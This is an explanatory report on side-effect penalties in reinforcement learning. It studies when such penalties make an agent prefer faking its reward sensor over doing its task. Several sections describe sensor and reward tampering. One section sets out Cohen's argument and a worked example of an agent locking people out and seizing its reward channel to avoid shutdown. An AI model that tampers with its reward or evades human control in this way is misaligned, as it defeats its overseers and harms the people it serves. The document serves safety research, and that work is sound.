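# Side-effect penalties and the incentive to tamper with reward sensors

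## Background: agents that are penalised for side effects and can fool their sensors

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact measure or impact regularizer, is a number that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward. The penalty grows with the agent's effect on the world, and is meant to prevent incidental damage without anyone having to list every kind in advance. Sensor tampering is a separate fault, in which the agent alters the input to its reward program so that the reward no longer reflects the state of the world.

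Faking a sensor reading often changes the world less than doing the job the sensor is meant to check, so a penalty on change can make faking the better choice for the agent. Whether it does depends on how the designers measure change, and the leading proposals measure it quite differently.

### The agent, the crate and the camera

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a reward function and a starting state. At each step the agent is in state s, takes action a, arrives in a new state s′ and receives reward r.

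Later reward usually counts for less than earlier reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state, V(s), is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed:

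Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q, and V(s) equals that highest Q. Work on side effects usually adds an action that does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines this action as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Suppose a robot is meant to push a crate into a loading bay. A camera points at the bay, and the robot receives a reward of 1 on every step when the image shows a crate there, and 0 otherwise. The robot can push the crate in, tape a picture of a crate over the lens, or do nothing. This example and its arithmetic are original to this report. The example has four states.

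| Crate | Lens | Reward the robot receives per step | Reward the designers would want to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| out | clear | 0 | 0 |
| in | clear | 1 | 1 |
| out | taped | 1 | 0 |
| in | taped | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that pushing and taping take one step each, that the reward depends on the state in which the robot arrives, and that γ = 0.9. At the start, the crate is out and the lens is clear. Pushing and taping each have a Q of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Doing nothing has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot loses one step of reward and can still push or tape afterwards. The reward therefore favours acting over doing nothing, but doesn't favour pushing over taping.

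We leave open for now whether the robot can peel the picture off again and whether it can drag the crate back out. Some penalties depend on these details.

### Observed and intended reward

The observed reward is what the agent receives, as produced by its sensors and reward program. The intended reward is what the designers would give if they could see the true state. The two reward columns differ only in the row where the crate is out and the lens is taped. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the observed reward.

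*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalises this split as a decision process with a true reward function and a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The corruption function maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. For the crate robot, it maps every true reward to 1 whenever the lens is taped.

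However clever an agent is, it can't work out from its rewards alone that the shower reward is bogus. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved this by pairing any world with a second one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the flip. The two worlds produce identical observations, so the agent behaves identically in both, and whatever earns it a lot of true reward in one earns it little in the other. If the agent has to allow for every possible reward function and every possible corruption, the worst-case shortfall of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The agent needs outside knowledge, such as the designers' knowledge of what the camera is for, to tell whether the corrupt reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

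In some settings, an agent can earn more observed reward by manipulating the measurement than by doing honest work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent that can always obtain the full reward of 1 through manipulation, while honest work earns at most m < 1 per step. Manipulation then has a higher Q-value in every state, by at least 1 − m, for any discount factor. They also trained two small language models whose reward was the grade they gave their own answers. On a summarisation task, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20.

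The crate robot is a milder case. Honest work also yields the full reward of 1 once the crate is in, so m = 1, the guaranteed gap is zero, and honest work ties with tampering. Almost anything can break this tie, including a side-effect penalty.

### Two places to tamper

An agent can corrupt its reward by changing the program that computes it or the readings that go into that program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two and illustrates both in the same small grid, where the task is to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area.

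*Reward function tampering* changes the program that computes the reward. In the version of the grid that illustrates it, two floor tiles hold the reward values of a diamond and a rock, and each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds.

*Sensor tampering*, which the 2021 paper calls RF-input tampering (RF for reward function), changes the program's input but not the program itself. Here the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view by visiting a certain tile. The paper compares them to little pictures taped to part of a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling the whole view with fake diamonds and then standing at the goal.

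It is not obvious why putting a photograph in front of a camera counts as tampering, since the camera still works in the sense that it shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define sensor tampering by the relationship between the sensor's reading and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship can vary somewhat, as when a robot turns its head, but tampering pushes it outside the range that the designers intended.

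They also note that if an agent steers by the same camera that feeds its reward, blinding the camera also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason to keep the camera's view accurate. An agent with separate sensors doesn't have that reason. The crate robot is such an agent, because it always knows which of the four states it is in and only the reward program uses the camera.

The older term *wireheading* loosely covers all of this, but authors define it differently. Africa and Ting reserve it for manipulating the measurement, while the 2021 paper mentions it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) applies it to an action that counts as sensor tampering under the definitions above. In that experiment, agents received a bonus for relieving simulated needs while they learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Some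 agents could also take an action that reset the needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 runs without it, on the same random seeds.

On the layouts Metoyer checked, solving the task was worth more than any amount of resetting, and the best policy found was to tamper once or twice and then solve the task. The problem was that the learning algorithm never learned this policy. A large enough penalty on each use of the reset action fixed this. In the setting where Metoyer varied the penalty, 3 of 20 runs solved the task with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did with a penalty of 0.1.

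That penalty applied to one action that the experimenter already knew was tampering. A side-effect penalty is calculated without such a label, so it penalises tampering, like everything else the agent does, according to the size of its effects.

### The penalty and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the way. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will knock it over if that saves even a little time. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets or walls, and they could not list every possible harm. The paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general.

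Most later proposals share one form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write out as

reward for a step = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R(s) is the reward the designers specified for the task. The baseline b is a comparison state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the actual state and the baseline, and the penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much that difference counts against the reward. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both fit this form. Relative reachability penalises the agent for making states harder to reach, and AUP penalises it for changing how much reward it could collect under other reward functions.

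Lindner and colleagues split a good reward function into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the surroundings. The second part is much harder to write because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so penalising change in general is a rough substitute for the second part.

A penalty is also more forgiving than a ban. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. Both involve breaking something for good, but the robot can walk around a vase, and nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette at any reward. With a penalty the numbers can come out right in both cases. Say the straight path is worth 10 and the detour 9, the omelette is worth 20, and breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 1. Any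 λ between 1 and 20 then sends the robot around the vase and still lets it cook. (The figures are made up; the logic is theirs.)

Finding a λ in that range takes trial and error. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the 2018 paper, suggested starting with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent begins to act. She called the method ad hoc and warned that too large a step could skip the useful range.

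The baseline and the deviation measure cause problems, some of which Amodei and colleagues identified at the start of the modern literature. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist all change, including change that other people make. If the baseline is what would happen under a passive policy, someone has to define "passive" for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the agent's influence over its surroundings, but noticed that this could cause the damage it was meant to prevent, by rewarding the agent for smashing a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

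The crate robot example is designed to avoid the baseline problem. Nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so the starting state and the do-nothing state are the same, with the crate out and the lens clear. We also assume that the penalty program reads the true state, including any tape on the lens. That leaves the choice of deviation measure.

### Paper against crate

Taping up the picture moves only a scrap of paper, while the real task moves a crate. The two actions were tied before any penalty was added, so a penalty that measures change by weight or volume makes the robot prefer the picture. Krakovna's recipe for choosing the penalty weight λ makes this worse, at least here. As λ is lowered from a high value, the first action worth taking is the one with the smallest penalty, which is taping up the picture. The designers would see the robot move and the camera report a crate in the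 bay, and would stop lowering λ.

A measure that tracks what has become impossible, rather than how much has moved, could rank the two actions the other way round. If the tape will never come off and the crate slides back out easily, this measure would penalise covering the lens more than moving the crate. The open question is which of the actual proposals behave like a measure of movement and which behave like a measure of what has become impossible.

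Few people have tested agents that are penalised for side effects and can fool their sensors, because research on side effects and research on tampering developed largely separately. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already discussed the two problems in separate sections, one with a robot that knocks over a vase and the other with a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. One of the paper's ideas against reward hacking is to make an agent indifferent to certain variables, such as its own reward function. Amodei and colleagues note that this seems related to avoiding side effects, but they don't pursue the connection.

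A year later Leike and colleagues built a test environment for each problem. In the side-effects grid, a box blocks the way to the goal, and a score hidden from the agent drops by 10 if the box ends up in a corner. The agent can't tamper with any sensor in that grid. In the tomato grid, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes all of them look watered. The hidden score in this grid counts the plants that are actually watered and ignores side effects. An agent with a side-effect penalty could therefore pass the box test without ever having the chance to fool its sensors.

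Work on side effects and work on tampering were divided by problem more than by researcher. Krakovna and Tom Everitt both co-wrote the gridworlds paper, the 2017 paper on corrupted reward and the 2021 paper on tampering. Yet the two problems were explained in separate posts, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* and, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Recent papers still separate the two problems. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses several of the gridworlds, with side effects and reward hacking in different ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) surveys earlier work ranging from side-effect penalties to tests of whether language-model agents take risky actions with their tools.

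The 2021 paper is the fullest treatment of tampering. It uses causal influence diagrams, graphs that show what an agent could gain by influencing each part of its world, to find designs that give the agent no reason to tamper. Its conclusion leaves side effects to future work, along with incentives from intrinsic objectives, which are goals built into the agent on top of its task. A side-effect penalty falls under both topics, since Krakovna and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic pseudo-reward.

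## How a penalty shifts the choice between doing the task and faking it

A deviation measure assigns a penalty to every action, whether the agent is doing the task or faking it. Many of the consequences for tampering depend only on how large the penalties are relative to the rewards, so they hold for any measure.

Consider an agent that can do its task honestly, fake the sensor reading or do nothing. Let R be the total discounted reward the agent receives from an option, and P the option's total penalty before it is multiplied by the penalty weight λ. Doing nothing has R = 0 and P = 0. The agent picks the option with the highest R − λP. The examples below, and the rule derived from them, are original to this text.

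### Three cases

Suppose that honest work has a reward of 10 and a side-effect penalty of 4, while faking has a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1. With the penalty weighted by λ, working is worth 10 − 4λ and faking is worth 8 − λ. The two are equal at λ ≈ 0.67, so the agent works below that point and fakes above it. A designer who raises λ from 0.5 to 1 as a precaution therefore causes the agent to tamper. Once λ passes 8, faking is worth less than zero and the agent does nothing.

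Faking can also yield more reward than the task, for instance when honest work never quite earns the full reward. Suppose faking is worth 20 with a penalty of 10, while honest work is still worth 10 with a penalty of 4. The agent fakes when λ is small, but faking loses value faster than working as λ rises. The two are equal when 20 − 10λ = 10 − 4λ, at λ ≈ 1.67. Above that, the agent works until 10 − 4λ reaches zero at λ = 2.5.

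If the fake worth 20 has a penalty of only 1, no λ leads to honest work, because the value of faking, 20 − λ, is always higher than the value of honest work, 10 − 4λ. The agent fakes up to λ = 20 and then does neither.

| Honest work | Faking | Agent works | Agent fakes | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at penalty 4 | 8 at penalty 1 | λ below 0.67 | λ from 0.67 to 8 | λ above 8 |
| 10 at penalty 4 | 20 at penalty 10 | λ from 1.67 to 2.5 | λ below 1.67 | λ above 2.5 |
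| 10 at penalty 4 | 20 at penalty 1 | never | λ below 20 | λ above 20 |

### Reward per unit of penalty

Write H and p for the reward and penalty of honest work, and F and q for those of faking. Honest work beats faking when H − λp > F − λq. If faking pays more, this can only happen when faking also has the larger penalty, and then λ has to exceed

(F − H) / (q − p).

Honest work must also beat doing nothing, which means that λ has to stay below H/p. A suitable λ exists only if the lower limit is smaller than the upper one, and that condition simplifies to

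F/q < H/p.

So when faking earns more in total, a penalty can restore honest work only if faking earns less reward per unit of penalty than honest work does. Honest work earns 2.5 per unit in all three cases. The fake worth 20 meets the condition when its penalty is 10, because it earns 2 per unit, but not when its penalty is 1, because it then earns 20 per unit.

The same comparison shows when a penalty does harm. If honest work earns more reward than faking, the agent stays honest without a penalty. Adding one creates a range of λ in which the agent fakes, provided that faking earns more reward per unit of penalty. The fake worth 8 earns 8 per unit. If both options earn the same reward, as they do for the crate robot, the agent prefers the one with the smaller penalty for any λ above zero.

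One way to set λ, as described above, is to start high and lower it until the agent begins to act. The agent will first do whatever earns the most reward per unit of penalty. If the fake is worth 8, the agent fakes first, and the designers would have to lower λ from 8 to below 0.67 before they saw any honest work. If the fake is worth 20 at penalty 10, the agent does honest work first, but the designers will see this only if they lower λ in small steps. If they halve λ from 3 to 1.5, they skip the whole range in which the agent works honestly, and it goes straight from doing nothing to faking.

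An agent usually has more than one way to cheat, and a λ that deters one may not deter another. Suppose the agent can choose between the fake worth 8 at penalty 1 and the fake worth 20 at penalty 10. If only the first is available, the agent does the task when λ is below 0.67, and if only the second is available, it does the task when λ is between 1.67 and 2.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the agent never does the task when both fakes are available, even though designers who checked each fake separately would have found a usable λ each time. The agent uses the fake worth 20 until λ reaches 1.33, and the fake worth 8 from there until λ reaches 8.

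Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem, though not with tampering in mind. In a chaotic environment, almost every action leads to a state far from the baseline and so gets a large penalty. The agent then does nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may fail to prevent real damage. If the penalties are also nearly equal, ranking options by reward per unit of penalty amounts to ranking them by reward alone, so faking the task comes out ahead whenever it yields more reward. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. It matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have outsized effects. In that case the penalty would help deter tampering, as long as the tampering is unusual and the task isn't.

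How far ahead the agent looks can also determine whether it does the task or fakes it, because work often needs repeating and a fake often doesn't. Suppose a robot can move a crate on every step, for a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.4 each time. Or it can tape a picture over the camera once, for a penalty of 10, and collect a reward of 1 per step from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, either plan earns a total discounted reward of 10, but the penalties total 4 for honest work and 10 for the tape, so the robot works at any λ up to 2.5. With γ = 0.99, either plan earns 100, and the penalty for honest work rises to 40 while the penalty for the tape stays at 10. The robot then tapes the camera at any λ between 0 and 10. Its preference switches at γ = 0.96, where the two penalties are equal. The tape has this advantage only if it is penalized once. A baseline that compares every later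 state with an untouched world would penalize it again on each step.

### A price on the tampering act alone

In the experiment with simulated needs and a reset action, Metoyer measured what happens as the penalty for tampering grows. The agents had three needs, for exploring, grasping things and opening doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew a little on every step. A need fell when the agent met it, by seeing a new view, picking something up or changing the state of a door. The agent's *drive* was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the bonus on each step was how much the drive had fallen. At the start the drive was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reset action set all three needs to zero, so using it on the first step gave a bonus of 0.75.

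The bonus has a ceiling. If the drive goes from D₀ to D₁ to D₂ and so on, the bonuses over an episode add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_last step − D_end) = D₀ − D_end.

Every drive value between the first and the last cancels. The drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀ = 0.75. A reset is a step on which the new drive is zero, so the limit still applies, as it does when later bonuses are discounted. An agent that never finishes the task therefore earns at most 0.75, however often it presses.

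Finishing the task is worth more. Metoyer searched for solutions on 200 layouts of each task and replayed those solutions with the bonus switched on. Where the agents could tamper, the best solution was worth at least 1.462 on every layout. Each best solution included one or two resets, because a reset takes one step and relieves all three needs.

The agents were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. With the reset action available, they finished the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 without it. The 80 runs covered four settings of 20 runs each, and no setting produced more than one success. In a second task, the agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. All 20 runs succeeded without the reset action, and none of 20 succeeded with it, though Metoyer had predicted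 6.

In one setting of the first task, adding the bonus to the task reward raised the number of successful runs from 11 of 20 to 20 of 20. When the agents could also press reset, only 1 of 20 runs succeeded, so the bonus alone did not cause the failures.

Metoyer then added a penalty for each press. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid with no need to explore, the best policy stopped tampering at a penalty of 0.0114 per press when needs grew by 1/160 per step, and 0.035 when they grew by 1/40. These thresholds are low because an agent that was going to solve the task anyway gained little by tampering. With no penalty, tampering added only 0.012 and 0.048 to the best policy's total.

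The training runs used the slower growth rate and gave these results:

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| no reset action | 20 of 20 | – |

The change came somewhere between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, but Metoyer didn't test any values in that range. At 0.1, some agents still pressed occasionally, and learning was slower than with no reset action, but every run succeeded. This was also a surprise, because the prediction for that penalty was 3 successes out of 20.

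Because this penalty applied only to the reset action, p was 0 in the notation above, and doing the task brought unlimited reward per unit of penalty. Raising the penalty could not make the agent abandon the task, and a penalty of 1 worked as well as 0.1. A general side-effect penalty would apply to picking up the key and opening the door as well as to the reset, which changes only three numbers.

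The following rough estimate is this report's own, calculated from the published figures. At the slower growth rate, solving the task without tampering is worth at least 1.419 on every layout, and not solving it is worth at most 0.75. A general penalty could therefore reduce the value of the solution by up to about 0.67 before giving up might become the better plan. If the penalty for one press has to be 0.1, the penalty for the whole solution can safely be up to about 6.7 times as large. A measure that counted moved and altered objects could easily exceed that ratio, since pressing the reset button moves nothing.

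### Why a trained agent may not follow the arithmetic

At penalties of 0 and 0.01, the best policy solves the task but the trained agents nearly always failed, so knowing the best policy isn't enough to predict what training will produce. The agents still chose almost at random among the seven actions, so they hadn't become expert at tampering either. In the first task they got the key in 73–92% of episodes, depending on the setting, but unlocked the door in only 14–17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. On replay they collected 93–96% of the maximum bonus, which was less than half of what a good solution would have earned.

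Metoyer offers an explanation but labels it untested. An agent that acts at random presses reset on about one step in seven, which is often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the bonus. The main thing it can still learn from the bonus is when to press. The reward for reaching the goal is rare and has to compete with steady relief in each batch of experience that PPO learns from. The logs are consistent with this explanation. Of the 80 runs, 79 reached the goal at some point, typically early on. Of those 79, 77 then failed, and only 7 of the 77 had begun to learn the way there.

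If λ is in the right range, doing the task honestly is the best policy, but an agent won't necessarily learn it. A penalty on tampering may have to be well above the level that would deter a perfect optimiser, and raising a general side-effect penalty also makes the task itself less attractive.

Alex Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility preservation, later raised a broader objection to predicting an agent's behaviour from its reward function. On this view, the training process uses reward to shape the agent, but the agent needn't come to want reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, uses dogs as an example. A dog trained with treats may raid the cupboard for more. But if a breeder picks the best performer from each litter, the dogs may never learn that anyone is selecting them, so they have no reason to interfere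 with the selection.

If Turner is right, the thresholds for λ can overstate the danger. A robot that has only pushed crates during training may keep pushing them even when taping the lens would score higher. It has never tried the tape, so neither the reward nor the penalty for taping has influenced it. But the thresholds can also understate the danger, because in the experiment with the reset action, the agents failed to learn an honest solution that would have scored higher.

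Cohen, the researcher interviewed on Hear This Idea, thinks the objection is little reassurance when agents are very capable. Suppose an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it can interfere with anything it observes. Cohen also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

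The hosts pointed out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and works only from lives creatures have actually lived, whereas a learning program with a model of the world can practise on simulated situations.

Much of this dispute comes from having different agents in mind. Cohen accepts that a narrow system such as a chess program may pursue its task without ever considering where its reward comes from. The thresholds for λ fit best when an agent plans ahead and compares outcomes, and they are a weaker guide to habits learned in training.

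### What the agent does after the first fake

A penalty that fails to stop an agent from faking a reading might still stop it from doing something worse. A robot with a taped-over camera does no useful work, but people can take the tape down. An agent that acts to keep them from removing it is more dangerous.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have a reason to tamper with its reward. When people send a reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can prove this wrong.

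On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test which is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

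The paper trick is not enough by itself, because people would notice and switch the agent off. To keep its reward high for a long time, the agent has to make sure that people can't intervene, and then that nothing else can either, such as a comet, in Cohen's example. An agent that loses no reward by using energy would use any amount of it to make a million years of full reward slightly more likely, even if that were already almost certain. It would eventually use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, including energy that people need to grow food.

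Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this. The agent guesses at the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, and it sees the value of testing its guesses. It considers neither hypothesis far-fetched at the start, and it loses little by testing them. Some course of action would give it control, and it can outwit the people who try to stop it.

Cohen remarks that people feel spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this feeling into an agent. A side-effect penalty is one attempt to build in something similar. The crate-moving robot with γ = 0.99 can serve as a test, and the arithmetic is again original to this text. The robot preferred the tape because nobody interfered. Suppose that on every step there is a 10% chance that someone finds the tape and switches the robot off, while people leave an honest robot alone. Each later step then counts for 0.99 × 0.9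 = 0.891 of the one before, so taping is worth 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2, instead of 100. Honest work is still worth 100 at a penalty of 40, and the robot chooses it at any λ below 2.5.

The robot might also be able to tape the lens and lock everyone out, which is again worth 100 and carries a penalty of 10 for the tape plus a penalty for the lock. If the lock's penalty is below 30, the total penalty is less than the 40 for honest work, and the robot locks people out at any λ above zero. If the lock's penalty is above 30, the robot goes back to moving crates. So a penalty can prevent the takeover, and the faking that depends on it, if the deviation measure rates taping the lens and locking people out as a bigger change overall than a lifetime of honest work.

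The endless fortification is much easier to prevent. Suppose the robot has locked people out and could build a comet defence that cuts the risk of losing its reward from one in a million per step to one in ten million. That would raise the value of its plan from about 99.990 to 99.999. With λ = 1, any penalty above 0.009 makes the defence not worth building. Each extra precaution gains the robot less than the one before, while the penalty for it needn't shrink.

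This protection weakens as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose the lock has a penalty of 100, incurred once. At γ = 0.99, taping and locking add up to 110 and honest work to 40, so the robot works. At γ = 0.999, honest work adds up to 400, so the robot takes over. Cohen likewise names short-sighted agents as an exception to the argument, and finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour taking over the world. However, such an agent might find a way to stop the clock that ends the hour.

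The penalty also has to reach the agent by a route that the agent can't take over. The crate robot's penalty program reads the true state, and the robot weighs the result in its plans. But if an agent learns of the penalty only through a lower reward number, the penalty is also consistent with the hypothesis that only this number matters. By seizing the channel that delivers the number, the agent can escape both the penalty and the need to do the task. The penalty can then deter it only if the amount charged for the steps leading up to the seizure outweighs everything the agent would gain afterwards, which is unlikely if the agent has a long horizon.

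Cohen and colleagues include risk aversion among the remedies they discuss, but not side-effect penalties. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, develop a version of risk aversion that penalises novelty instead of the size of a change. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and a lot to lose. For example, an agent that expects 0.9 per step would refuse a new plan that yields either 1 or −100 if it put the chance of −100 above about 0.1%. When the agent's expectations fall below a set level, it hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system.

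Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, while pursuing reward, this agent never brings about an event with a simple enough description unless a mentor has done so before. Taping a picture over a lens is arguably such an event, and it doesn't matter that the picture weighs less than a crate. The proof concerns an idealised agent and depends on what the mentors do. If one of them ever covers the lens, even to clean it, the guarantee no longer applies to covering the lens.

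## Penalties on making states harder to reach

The deviation measure determines how large a side-effect penalty is for doing the task and for tampering with the reward sensor, and therefore which of the two the penalty favours. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how many situations the agent has put out of reach. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised for every situation it can no longer reach without the vase.

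### From reversibility to relative reachability

An older idea is to penalise an agent for losing the way back to the baseline state. Suppose the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps. In a world without chance events, the reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = γᵣᴺ

where γᵣ is a discount factor for reachability, separate from the one for reward. If γᵣ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, the agent's own state has 1, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. Setting γᵣ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The reversibility penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state).

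This penalty can't grow once the agent can no longer return to its starting state, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized the same as breaking one. A post from the Future of Life Institute adds that if the task itself requires something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, later irreversible acts add no penalty. Tampering can go unpenalized for the same reason. If a crate can't come back out of the loading bay, a robot that has delivered it could glue a picture over the camera lens without increasing its penalty.

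Relative reachability compares the routes to every state, not just the route back. For a current state s and a baseline b, the penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. Each term is the amount by which state x has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline. If x has become easier to reach, the term is zero, so gains never cancel losses.

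Krakovna and colleagues work through a case in which a robot can break either or both of two vases. At the start, the robot can reach all four possible states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. Breaking both raises the penalty to 3/4. The reversibility penalty is 1 in either case.

The difference between the reversibility and relative reachability penalties matters in the grid where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, or take a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where it stays movable. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The reversibility penalty is 1 for both, so the agent takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because the box can't be moved out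 of the corner and every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it has a known drawback: the agent may resist changes that other people make, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. In their test grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The crate robot could interfere by blocking a technician who has come to replace the camera, because the replacement would make the states with the old camera permanently unreachable.

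The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop the customer. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work. In a second grid, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline world. With discounting, saving it brings a small penalty, because states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away. After collecting the reward, the agent can remove this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

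The *stepwise inaction baseline* replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. After the agent rescues the vase, the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has nothing to offset.

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a table of Q-values by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results average over 20 runs. Relative reachability, with gains ignored, gave these results:

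| Baseline | Sushi | Vase, discounted | Vase, undiscounted | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish | leaves the vase safe | leaves the vase safe | avoids the corner |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | leaves the vase safe | avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | leaves the vase safe | leaves the vase safe | avoids the corner |

The reversibility penalty failed the box test with every baseline. It passed the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, but Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that this was an artefact. The belt keeps moving, so the agent can never restore the starting state, and the penalty is the same whatever the agent does.

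These tests used a favourable penalty weight λ. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function, which represented what the designers wanted. The crate robot's designers rely on the camera because they can't compute such a function. The tests therefore show what each penalty can achieve at a good λ, but not that designers who see only the observed reward would find that λ.

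The vase grid also produced reward gaming. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward each time. The fix was to let the vase get ahead of the agent so that the agent could never catch up.

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, but it has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, doing nothing can't save the vase once it is falling. When the vase breaks, the outcome therefore matches the baseline, and the agent gets no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing two simulated futures, one in which the agent takes its latest action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips that action and continues to do nothing.

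The crate robot could exploit such a delay by balancing the picture above the lens and waiting for a draught to blow it into place. It would avoid the penalty this way if not for the simulated futures, which cause it to be penalised when it balances the picture. If the picture lands three steps later and can never come off, the undiscounted penalty for covering the lens drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. The reward for the fake shrinks by the same factor, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

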